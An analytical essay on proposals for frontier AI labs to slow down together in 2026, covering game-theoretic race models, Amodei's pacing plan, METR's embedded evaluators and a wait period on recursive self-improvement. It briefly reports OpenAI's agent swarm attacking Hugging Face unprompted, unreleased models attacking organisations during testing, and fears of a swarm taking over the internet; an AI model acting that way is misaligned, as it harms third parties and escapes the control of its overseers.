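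Siegler noted that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon had both said they were comfortable with others leading at the frontier. Both companies are big investors in OpenAI and Anthropic and profit if either does well, so they have less to gain from overtaking a paused OpenAI than Google, Meta or xAI do.

### How large an effect would anyone have noticed?

Even a determined effort to exploit the pauses might not have been visible in Epoch AI's index. The frontier has recently risen by about 14 points a year on that index, so a competitor that worked 50 per cent faster for two weeks would have gained an extra week of progress, or about a quarter of a point. If it had worked that fast from OpenAI's disclosure of the incident on 21 July to the restart on 28 August, and again from 20 September to 1 October, a total of seven weeks, it would have gained slightly under one point. Epoch AI's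 range of uncertainty for a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, covers 11 points.

Rankings don't show whether competitors sped up while OpenAI was holding back either, because a change in the scoring method affected them more than a few weeks of faster work would have. In early September Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quoted results from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On its Intelligence Index, OpenAI's Astra scored 61, the same as the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored five points higher, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 also beat Astra. After Artificial Analysis revised the index on 7 September, Astra shared first place with Fable 5.1.

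Competitors also had little to gain. OpenAI restarted within weeks, sold its existing models throughout and then released Astra. A company that had disrupted its own plans to exploit the pause would have gained a small, brief advantage. A six-month halt to all of OpenAI's frontier training would tempt rivals far more, so their conduct in 2026 is poor evidence of how they would respond to one.

Still, the lack of a leak makes it somewhat less likely that Google or Meta ordered staff to hurry while OpenAI dealt with a safety problem. An executive who wanted to exploit the pause would have good reason to keep quiet about it, but more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed the letter about pacing. An order to hurry would probably have reached some of them, and they might well have objected in public. This reasoning is weaker for xAI, because Nolan doesn't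 list its employees among the signatories.

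## September 2026: a model in which firms can slow down, resume and conceal progress

OpenAI restarted its largest training run within weeks of holding it back. That can't happen in the July model, where a firm that stops can never start again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, dated 24 September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh dropped this restriction and studied when two firms that care only about profit would hold back without a government forcing them to. Firms in the new model can slow down by any amount and resume whenever they like, and in one version they can make progress that their rival doesn't see.

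### Speed, safety and danger

At every moment, each of the two firms chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Racing for one unit of time adds one unit to a firm's capability, while pausing leaves it unchanged.

A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, also between 0 and 1. It represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, and the firms can't influence it. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard rate that may grow with the distance, and a disaster permanently ends the profits of both. A firm that pauses above the threshold remains exposed until the threshold catches up, because its existing models are still dangerous. To develop as fast as possible without any risk, a firm has to reach the threshold and then move along it at speed *g*, which is what pacing means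 in the model.

A firm's own progress raises its profit at a proportional rate *a*, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a rate *b*. Since *a* is larger than *b*, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development costs nothing. The discount rate *r* must exceed *a* − *b*, because otherwise an endless race without a disaster would be infinitely valuable.

Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger in a single number, the effective hazard. It is the constant hazard rate that would give an endless joint race from the threshold the same value as the actual hazard does. If the hazard is *h* everywhere above the threshold, the effective hazard is also *h*. In one of their examples, the hazard rises by about 6.4 for each unit of distance above the threshold, and the effective hazard is 0.9.

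The calculations below use *a* = 2, *b* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, with a constant hazard unless stated otherwise. With these numbers, two firms that race side by side double their profits every 0.69 units of time. If we assume for illustration that this doubling takes a year, one unit of time is about 17 months.

### Three levels of danger

Suppose two firms are level at the threshold. If both pace forever, their profits grow at the rate *g*(*a* − *b*), so in multiples of its current profit each firm is worth

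1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)), which is 0.4.

If both race forever, profits grow at *a* − *b* but a disaster may end them, and each firm is worth

1/(*r* − (*a* − *b*) + *h*), which is 1/(2 + *h*).

A joint race is worth more than joint pacing when *h* is below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*). In that case nothing can keep the firms at the threshold, because a firm that races gets at least the value of a joint race whatever its rival does.

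There is also an upper cutoff for the hazard *h*, (1 − *g*)*a*, above which a leader at the threshold does better by slowing down when its rival always races. Slowing down reduces the leader's profit growth by (1 − *g*)*a* but avoids the hazard. The rival's progress reduces the leader's profit at the same rate either way.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that these two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions.

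| Effective hazard | With the numbers above | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*)** | Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium, and lasting joint pacing is not |
| **Between the cutoffs** | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| **Above (1 − *g*)*a*** | Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing in every situation is not |

The regions correspond to three familiar games if each firm must choose at the start to pace or race and can't change its choice later. The payoffs in the next table follow from the paper's assumptions, although the paper doesn't present them this way.

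| Hazard rate | Both pace | Race alone | Both race | Pace alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.4** | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.29 | Deadlock |
| **0.8** | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.26 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **1.2** | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.24 | Assurance game |

So in this model, the dispute about which game AI companies are playing is about how dangerous AI is compared with how much faster profits grow in a race.

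In the middle region, pacing can survive although the one-off game is a prisoner's dilemma, because a firm that starts racing soon causes its rival to race too. At a hazard rate of 0.8, a firm gets 0.43 from racing alone, 0.40 if both firms pace and 0.36 if both race. Its rival sees the move at once and races too, so a firm that starts racing gets 0.36 and would have done better by pacing. The grim strategy is enough to sustain pacing, and Fudenberg and Koh show that its threat is credible as long as the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff.

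Above the upper cutoff, a joint race is less likely but still possible. If two firms are level and one will race regardless, the other can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because its rival determines how far the frontier is above the threshold. Even at a hazard rate of 1.2, a firm whose rival races gets 0.31 from racing and only 0.24 from pacing. Racing fails as a rule for every situation in this region because a firm with a lead would stop racing.

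This also helps reconcile the paper with a result that seems to contradict it. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the danger of catastrophe does not slow a race, however large the danger is. Every player faces the same risk whoever deploys the technology, so the risk cancels out when a player decides how soon to act. The risk also cancels out here when a firm is level with a rival that never slows down. It no longer does when the firm can remove the danger by holding back, either because the firm is in the lead or because its rival will hold back too.

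Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. Firms give up less by pacing when the safe speed is close to full speed. At a hazard rate of 0.6, racing is the only possible outcome if *g* is 0.2. Both outcomes are possible if *g* is 0.5, and the hazard is above the upper cutoff if *g* is 0.8. But Fudenberg and Koh find that if the hazard grows gradually with the distance from the threshold, a joint race can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Racing firms then take a long time to get far enough above the threshold to be in much danger.

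### Catching up while a rival waits

The pacing equilibrium covers unequal firms as well, and its rules are not what one might expect of a truce:

- A firm that is behind races at full speed until it draws level.
- A firm that is ahead can race to a point of its choosing and then wait for its rival. While it waits, it moves along the threshold if it is on it, and pauses if it is above it.
- Two firms that are level race up to the threshold and then pace.

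A follower that uses its rival's slowdown to catch up is therefore cooperating. It adds no danger, because the hazard depends only on the more advanced firm. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if the follower caught up more slowly, waiting would become less attractive to the leader, which wants the period of shrinking profits to be short. The follower would be defecting if it kept racing after drawing level at the threshold.

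The difficulty for the leader is that it can't tell the two kinds of follower apart until they have caught up. In the paper's example, the effective hazard is 0.9, and the leader is at the threshold with a lead of 0.1, about seven weeks of racing. If it paces, its rival needs 0.2 units of time to draw level. During that time the leader's own progress adds as much to its profit as its rival's progress takes away. What happens next makes all the difference:

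- If the leader races from the start, it gets 0.3448.
- If it paces until its rival draws level, and the rival then races on, the leader has to race too and gets 0.3396.
- If it paces and the rival then paces as well, the leader gets 0.3699.

Fudenberg and Koh report the first two figures, and the third follows from their formula. A temporary slowdown therefore loses the firm about 1.5 per cent of its value against a rival that always races, but gains it about 7 per cent against one that will settle for a tie. So the leader should wait if it thinks there is more than a 17 per cent chance that its rival will pace once they are level. That threshold is low, but it applies only to a small lead.

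A larger lead makes waiting less attractive. At a constant hazard rate of 0.9, a leader at the threshold waits only if its lead is below 0.29, or about five months of racing. At 0.8 the limit is about three months, and at 0.6 it is three weeks. A leader whose lead exceeds the limit races forever, even though its rival would have paced after catching up. A leader waits regardless of the size of its lead only if the hazard rate is above the upper cutoff.

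This is the opposite of Bostrom's 2017 argument that a developer with a long lead can stop for safety work and stay in front. The leader in this model can't speed up safety, and joint pacing begins only once its lead has gone, so a larger lead would take longer to lose. Which of the two fits a real company depends on whether it can make its models safer by itself during a pause or has to wait for the rest of the world.

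Even firms that would willingly have paced from the start may refuse a long pause once they are too far above the threshold. If two level firms are already above it, pausing means giving up growth while the danger continues. At a hazard rate of 0.8, a pause is worthwhile only if they are less than 0.05 units above the threshold, so that safety would catch up within about seven weeks. If they are further above it, both race forever, and at a constant hazard rate a disaster is then eventually certain. At a rate of 1.2, they would accept a pause of at most a little over three months.

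If the hazard grows with the distance from the threshold, a leader that intends to pause may race for a while first. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader already above the threshold does better by going a little further before it stops. This acceleration shortly before a pause is part of the pacing equilibrium, though it looks like bad faith to an observer.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that when firms are patient enough that *r* + *h* is less than *a*, and the hazard is in the middle region, two firms can both earn more by taking turns racing than by pacing. One races while the other waits, then they swap, and any departure from the schedule starts an endless race. (A discount rate of 1.2 and a hazard rate of 0.6 would meet the conditions, but the discount rate of 3 used here is too high.) An outsider who saw one company stop while the other pressed ahead would probably think the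 second was exploiting the pause, even though both were keeping to their arrangement. The arrangement would still be bad for everyone else, because it carries a risk of disaster that pacing avoids.

### Progress that a rival can't see

In the model so far, each firm always sees its rival's capability. To allow for unreleased models, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, *L*, between developing a capability and deploying it. Until the firm deploys it, a new capability is invisible to the rival, brings in no profit and creates no danger.

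Suppose two firms have agreed to pace at the threshold, and one secretly starts racing. Its rival learns of this only when the racing firm deploys its first results, *L* units of time later, and then races as well. By then the firm that deviated has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which its rival can never close because both now move at full speed.

To see whether this pays, take the two stages separately, counting from the first deployment. In the first stage, the firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, while the paced progress of its rival lowers it at 0.5. Profit therefore grows at 1.5, against a discount rate of 3 and a hazard rate of *h*, so the expected present value of each moment's profit shrinks at 1.5 + *h*. Once the rival's faster progress arrives, it shrinks at 2 + *h* instead. If the rival never responded, secret racing would be worth 1/(1.5 + *h*). If it responded immediately,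 it would be worth 1/(2 + *h*), the same as a joint race. With a lag of *L*, the payoff is a weighted average of these two values:

(1 − *E*)/(1.5 + *h*) + *E*/(2 + *h*), where *E* = exp(−(1.5 + *h*)*L*).

Pacing is worth 0.4. Setting the two equal and solving for *E* gives *E* = 0.8(1 − *h*)(2 + *h*), so the longest lag at which pacing can survive is

*L* = −ln(0.8(1 − *h*)(2 + *h*))/(1.5 + *h*).

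The table gives the results, calculated from the paper's formula. The last column uses the earlier assumption that a joint race would double profits in a year.

| Hazard rate | Secret racing, never discovered | Discovered at once | Longest tolerable lag | In months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |
| **0.6** | 0.476 | 0.385 | 0.09 | 1.5 |
| **0.8** | 0.435 | 0.357 | 0.35 | 6 |
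| **0.9** | 0.417 | 0.345 | 0.61 | 10.5 |
| **1 or more** | 0.400 or less | 0.333 or less | Any | Any |

At a hazard rate of 0.5, a joint race is worth the same as pacing, so the threat of one deters nobody and even the shortest lag makes racing worthwhile. At 1 and above, a firm wouldn't gain by racing even if its rival never found out, so monitoring is unnecessary. The limit on the lag rises steeply between these values, so two executives who agree that AI is dangerous could disagree completely about whether a pact would hold if their estimates of the danger differ moderately.

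These limits are on the low side, because a discount rate of 3 is very high. Using the same conversion to months, it makes a dollar of profit a year from now worth an eighth of a dollar today. At a discount rate of 1.5 and a hazard rate of 0.8, the longest tolerable lag more than doubles, from 0.35 to 0.82, or about 14 months. Patient firms care more about the long race that would follow a discovery, so pacing could be fragile if firms become less patient in a crisis. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites work by Growiec and Prettner, who found that people become more impatient as existential risk increases.

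Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release, a lag that would just reach the limit at a hazard rate of 0.8. The model therefore implies that longer safety testing before release can make a joint slowdown harder to sustain, because it keeps a company's progress hidden for longer unless the company tells its rivals what it is testing.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, perhaps through an embedded evaluator. Unlike in the July model, a shorter lag never does harm here. But the firms in this model start level and know it, so transparency can reveal only cheating. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that information about rivals' capabilities can raise the risk, but an evaluator who reported only whether a company was keeping to the agreed pace would avoid some of that problem.

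The assumption that hidden models are harmless fits the events of 2026 badly, because unreleased models attacked real organisations during testing. If a secret model could cause a disaster before it earned any money, a firm that understood the danger would have less reason to race in secret. Secret racing would also be worse for everyone else, who would be exposed to the risk without knowing that a firm had broken the pact.

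Immediate discovery doesn't guarantee that firms will slow down. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms that expect each other to race can keep racing, whatever the discovery delay or level of danger. Transparency makes a truce possible, but someone still has to make a credible proposal.

### When safety depends on the firms

In this model, firms can wait for safety to improve but can't improve it themselves. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead model firms that produce their own safety. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of what they call doom.

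The main result is that when the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to lead to doom once it does. With enough firms, building AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, yet no firm drops out.

A firm can rationally join a race that it expects to leave it worse off. Suppose winning safely is worth 100 to a firm, a disaster is worth −1,000, and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent whoever wins. The winner's expected payoff is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000, or −120. The expected payoff for a firm that stays out is −200, because it faces the same risk of disaster with no chance of winning. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that firms that will be affected anyway "may as well participate". An executive can therefore sincerely warn that the race is a mistake and still spend billions on it, and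 can support regulation for the same reason.

According to UChicago Harris, the model shows that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. One plausible reason is that a firm facing a slower rival can put more into safety without falling behind. By contrast, the follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model at first uses the leader's slowdown to catch up.

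The two results concern different things. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms choose once, so a commitment lasts for the whole race. A two-week pause that a company can end whenever it likes is hardly a commitment of that kind, and their result doesn't imply that rivals would respond to such a pause. A permanent rule that reserves part of a company's computing power for safety work would be much closer to the commitment they model.

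In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward. When there are few firms, it also makes AGI safer, because they put enough of the extra into safety, but in a crowded race it makes doom more likely. Restricting chips to slow everyone down could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only a few leading firms. A cautious public project could help by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to take more care.

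The same reasoning applies to hiring during a pause. If a paused company's researchers moved to an existing rival and the company left the race for good, fewer firms would share the industry's resources, which in this model lowers the danger. If the researchers left to found several new companies, the danger would rise. A short pause in which nobody leaves would not change the number of firms or their resources.

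If the same were true in Fudenberg and Koh's setting, and a pause freed people and computers for safety research, *g* would rise. An increase from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the cutoffs from 0.5 and 1 to 0.4 and 0.8, so two firms facing a hazard rate of 0.45 could sustain a truce that was impossible before. But Anthropic has argued that a developer that falls behind loses its ability to do safety research. If safety researchers need frontier models to study, a long pause at the frontier could instead slow the rise of the safety threshold.

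### How dangerous AI would have to be

Both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know the hazard rate exactly. Nobody knows the rate for AI, but published guesses can be compared with the cutoffs. The lower cutoff depends only on how fast safety advances and how much profits grow in a race. If racing would double the firms' profits every year and *g* is 0.5, joint pacing requires a hazard rate of 0.35 a year, which is a 29 per cent chance of disaster each year.

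Few people think the danger is that high. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AGI leads to human extinction within three decades. Spread evenly, that is between 0.4 and 0.7 per cent a year. The paper also cites a figure of 10 to 25 per cent from Amodei. Even if all of the 25 per cent fell within the next five years, the annual chance would be under 6 per cent. If these guesses are anywhere near right, the danger is far too low to keep firms that care only about profit from racing, and better monitoring would not help them stop.

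Two things could change that conclusion. First, a disaster in the model is any event that permanently ends both firms' profits. An accident that led governments to shut down the industry for good would count even if it killed no one, and that is presumably more likely than extinction. Second, safety might keep up better than assumed. With *g* at 0.9, the cutoff falls to just under 7 per cent a year.

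The other omission matters more. The firms count only their own lost profits and ignore what a disaster would do to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge in a footnote that pacing would be easier to support if firms took some account of those losses. The effect could be large. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1 per unit of time, or about 7 per cent a year, and each firm adds a fixed loss *K* to its own whenever it considers a disaster. A joint race is then worth

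1/2.1 − 0.1*K*/3.1,

which falls below the 0.4 from pacing when *K* exceeds 2.4, or about six times what the firm itself is worth under joint pacing. At Hinton's higher figure, the multiple is about 70. If a catastrophe would cost the rest of the world a thousand times the value of the firm, an executive who gave that loss a weight of 7 per cent would prefer joint pacing even then. So for moderate risks, whether a company would honour a truce depends less on its market than on whether the people in charge care about anyone outside it.

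As in the July model, whether a truce holds also depends on whether the firms agree about the danger. A firm that puts the hazard rate at 0.4 prefers a joint race, so the threat of a race doesn't restrain it. It will break any truce, even if its rival can see everything it does. Better evidence about the danger might change its mind, but learning more about its rival's models wouldn't.

### More firms and different thresholds

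The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) counts twelve leading AI companies, where the model has two. If a third firm harmed each of its rivals as much as the second does, the lower cutoff would fall to (1 − *g*)(*a* − 2*b*), because a race against two rivals is worth less than a race against one, so the threat of a race deters more. This extension is too simple to rely on because it assumes that every firm sees the danger the same way. With twelve firms, it is much more likely that at least one is an optimist that would rather race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result on crowded races also suggests that more firms would mean more danger.

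Competition can also cause delay. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments. Firms are more likely to rush when their technologies are similar. A company waiting to learn from a competitor's release gains nothing from that competitor's pause, and may wait longer.

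Perhaps the most demanding assumption is that both firms see the same safety threshold. According to The Korea Times, nine of the twelve companies have set thresholds at which a model becomes powerful enough to need extra caution, but they have no common benchmark. Suppose two firms face a hazard rate of 0.8 and each sees everything the other does, but firm B places the threshold 0.1 units higher than firm A does, a difference of about seven weeks of racing. A begins to pace at its threshold, while B keeps racing until it reaches its own, believing it is keeping the agreement. A sees that it is behind and, following the rules of the pacing equilibrium, races to catch up. When it draws level, it is 0.1 units above what it considers safe, twice as far as it can go and still find a pause worthwhile. A therefore races on forever, though neither firm meant to defect.

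## September to December 2026: proposals to slow down together, and Anthropic's delayed training run

To keep a truce, two companies need to roughly agree on where the danger starts and be able to see whether the other is holding back. In 2026, people inside the AI industry began proposing ways to do both.

The first proposal was the employees' July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,178 signatures, according to Inc. Russia. The signatories wanted international work on mechanisms that could slow frontier AI if necessary, not an immediate slowdown, so OpenAI and Anthropic could endorse it without giving anything up. Around the same time, Altman said on a podcast that the main difficulty was slowing down without letting the largest developers use regulation to shut out competitors, and without appearing to collude.

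### Amodei's three steps

In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, which he called recursive self-improvement. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

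He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company, the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

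Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't slow anything down by itself. The second step is meant to stop one company from exploiting another's restraint. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would let evaluators in too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan.

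Musk's version differed from Amodei's. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Musk's comment that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that does this can still use the withheld model to build the next one. If its rival had slowed both research and releases, the rival would fall behind, even though each company was pacing by its own definition.

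Altman set out his own version a few days later. Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* quotes him as saying that pacing doesn't mean stopping, but does mean going more slowly than a company could. OpenAI had started writing a safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expected to make a model much more capable. That is a real burden, but each company decides for itself what counts as a good argument.

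The governments that would have to support the second and third steps were less willing. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development through technological barriers. Meta was the clearest dissenter among the large American developers, since Zuckerberg had already rejected an industry-wide slowdown.

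Later in September, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that, according to Amodei, recommends steps similar to his first. He welcomed it but didn't think it was enough. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his argument that even one company breaking its voluntary commitments can put the public in danger. This is the usual argument for a law, and he outlined one on 30 November in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

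In the second essay, Amodei also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In Davos ten months earlier, he had said he would prefer a pause if every competitor paused too. His first reason against a pause is that it would leave out authoritarian states, and the two statements are compatible if he now means only that kind of pause. But his other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely, would also count against a pause that included everyone. Zvi wants him to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that all relevant parties joined. Until he does, competitors can't tell whether Anthropic would match a full stop or only a slower pace.

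### Evaluators and the access they received

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for making pacing commitments verifiable. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. If two rivals both had embedded evaluators, each could learn that the other was breaking its commitment before the evidence appeared in a product. This would shorten the monitoring lag that makes secret racing profitable in Fudenberg and Koh's September model.

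Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given inside access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, which is more than other evaluators get.

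| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| **2** | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions | None named |
| **3** | Similar to an employee's | Much as in the second tier | METR |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories the two agreed on in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains. These terms are better than the ones the companies first wanted. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

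METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says the architecture is off limits because the evaluators may also work for other companies and Anthropic fears leaks. For the same reason, METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This is awkward for a joint slowdown, because an organisation that worked inside several competitors would be best placed to compare their pace, but also to leak one company's methods to another.

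Evaluators could fail to catch a defector for more ordinary reasons too. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The companies also choose their own evaluators. And Zvi thinks the promise of employee-like access has not been fully kept, because companies have intellectual property to protect even when they have nothing else to hide.

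In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. METR thought much of the speedup came from AI itself. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's campaign, says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

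The estimate shows that an insider can measure a company's speed, which outsiders can hardly do. But news that a rival has doubled its pace could alarm a competitor into speeding up. A report that a company was keeping to an agreed limit would be more reassuring. METR could not have issued one in November because no such limit existed.

An evaluator such as METR also couldn't stop a company that broke a promise to slow down. It could publish its finding, but somebody else would have to respond.

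### Capability thresholds

A government could respond. Amodei's outline for a federal law has five parts: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Pacing would let the government block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds if safety and security have not improved to match. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed his own capability thresholds on 22 November.

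If a careful leader stopped at a common legal threshold to do safety work, its rivals could catch up but couldn't lawfully overtake it. This resembles the pacing equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's September model, in which the leader waits and the follower races until they are level. A common threshold would also prevent two companies from accidentally falling out because they had set different thresholds.

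But a threshold needs reliable tests. Anthropic had already found that its models could pass quick tests of biological knowledge, but that this didn't show whether they were dangerous. A rule about training is even harder to apply, because a regulator has to predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. Companies might also design their models or their reports to stay just below the threshold. Zvi makes this point about mandatory risk assessments. He can't see how to specify one that xAI or Meta would find hard to game if they chose to, and he says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could do the same.

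While the leader waited at the limit, a follower could also buy chips, hire researchers and plan a very large training run to start as soon as the regulator raised the limit. It is debatable whether that counts as exploiting the pause, but it would give the leader a reason to keep its wait short.

Democratic Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Companies that expected the ban to last would have less reason to prepare for a restart, though foreign developers would still be free to continue.

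### A legal wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei's speed limit, which is more specific than his thresholds, would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build later ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait. He compares the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep a self-reinforcing process slow enough for people to study each model before it contributes to the next.

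The cost of waiting depends on how much the new model would speed up research. Suppose it makes the work *s* times as fast as the older models do, and the company has to wait *w* days. The older models do *w* days' worth of work in that time, which the new one would have done in *w*/*s* days. As long as the project lasts longer than the wait, the company therefore loses

*w*(1 − 1/*s*) days.

| Speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
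|---|---|---|---|
| **1.25 times** | 3 days lost | 12 days lost | 18 days lost |
| **2 times** | 7 days lost | 30 days lost | 45 days lost |
| **10 times** | 13 days lost | 54 days lost | 81 days lost |

So a company loses little by following the rule when AI is only a modest help in research, and loses more as the danger Amodei describes comes closer. The table also shows what a company could gain by skipping the wait. If a new model doubles the speed of research, a company that studies it for 90 days before using it falls 45 days behind a rival that doesn't wait. A law that made both wait would remove that gap.

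The waiting period would not protect a company that delays the training itself. If a rival finishes its model six weeks earlier, it also finishes its waiting period six weeks earlier and keeps its six-week lead.

The wait also doesn't cap the speed of research, because older models can keep helping. Suppose each generation needs six months of work at the original speed and makes research twice as fast as the one before. Without a wait, the generations after the first new model would take 3 months, then 1.5, then 0.75, with the intervals shrinking towards zero within six months. With a three-month wait, the next six generations would take 4.5, 3, 1.5, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 months, or a year in total. The loop is far slower, but it still speeds up. The numbers are invented, and real research may hit limits such as a chip shortage long before then, but the example suggests why Amodei would want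 the power to extend the wait and a separate limit on capability.

Enforcement would be difficult because an inspector would have to see internal records of how a company used its unreleased models. The 14-day version that Anthropic has adopted for itself exempts safety work, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides where safety work ends and capabilities work begins. Teaching a model to check another model's code, for instance, could reasonably count as either.

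Anthropic's version also covers only models that advance the frontier. If a law copied that wording, a company slightly behind the leader could use each new model immediately and would catch up faster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a truce between unequal firms begins this way, though some would see the exemption as a loophole.

The law would bind only companies under American jurisdiction, so Amodei proposes slowing China by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres and protecting American models from theft. According to InfoCom, he argues that a longer lead over China would give American companies room to be more careful. He sees the lead as a chance to work on safety, provided the United States takes steps to preserve it, whereas opponents of a pause commonly cite the lead as a reason not to slow down.

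### Antitrust law

Amodei's second step raises an antitrust problem that embedded evaluators and a federal speed limit do not. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to restrict output is a classic example. Two companies that agreed to release fewer models, or to improve them more slowly, could be accused of restricting output even if they wanted to prevent a disaster. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

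Altman was less worried, at least about first steps. In his September statement he said that OpenAI didn't need an antitrust exemption or new legislation to start showing that it was acting responsibly. He and Amodei may not disagree, because a company can write safety cases or invite auditors on its own. The legal risk grows when companies discuss how fast each of them will go, which a joint pause would require.

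On 11 September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Altman had told staff OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though agreement could be hard to reach. Such a private deal would have little force even if everyone signed it, because courts don't enforce illegal agreements. A company that paused could not sue a competitor that secretly carried on, and might even have to defend itself for having made the agreement.

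Companies can legally pause one after another as long as each decides for itself. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in the summer of 2026, when both stopped some training after similar incidents. But a company that pauses this way has no assurance about its rivals beyond what it can see. Legislation would solve the problem more completely, because companies would be obeying the government and wouldn't need each other's agreement.

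### The charge that pacing protects incumbents

Some people also suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown because they are leading. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of pursuing "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes regulation for its own benefit. Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. He thought people like Clark and Amodei weren't faking their concern.

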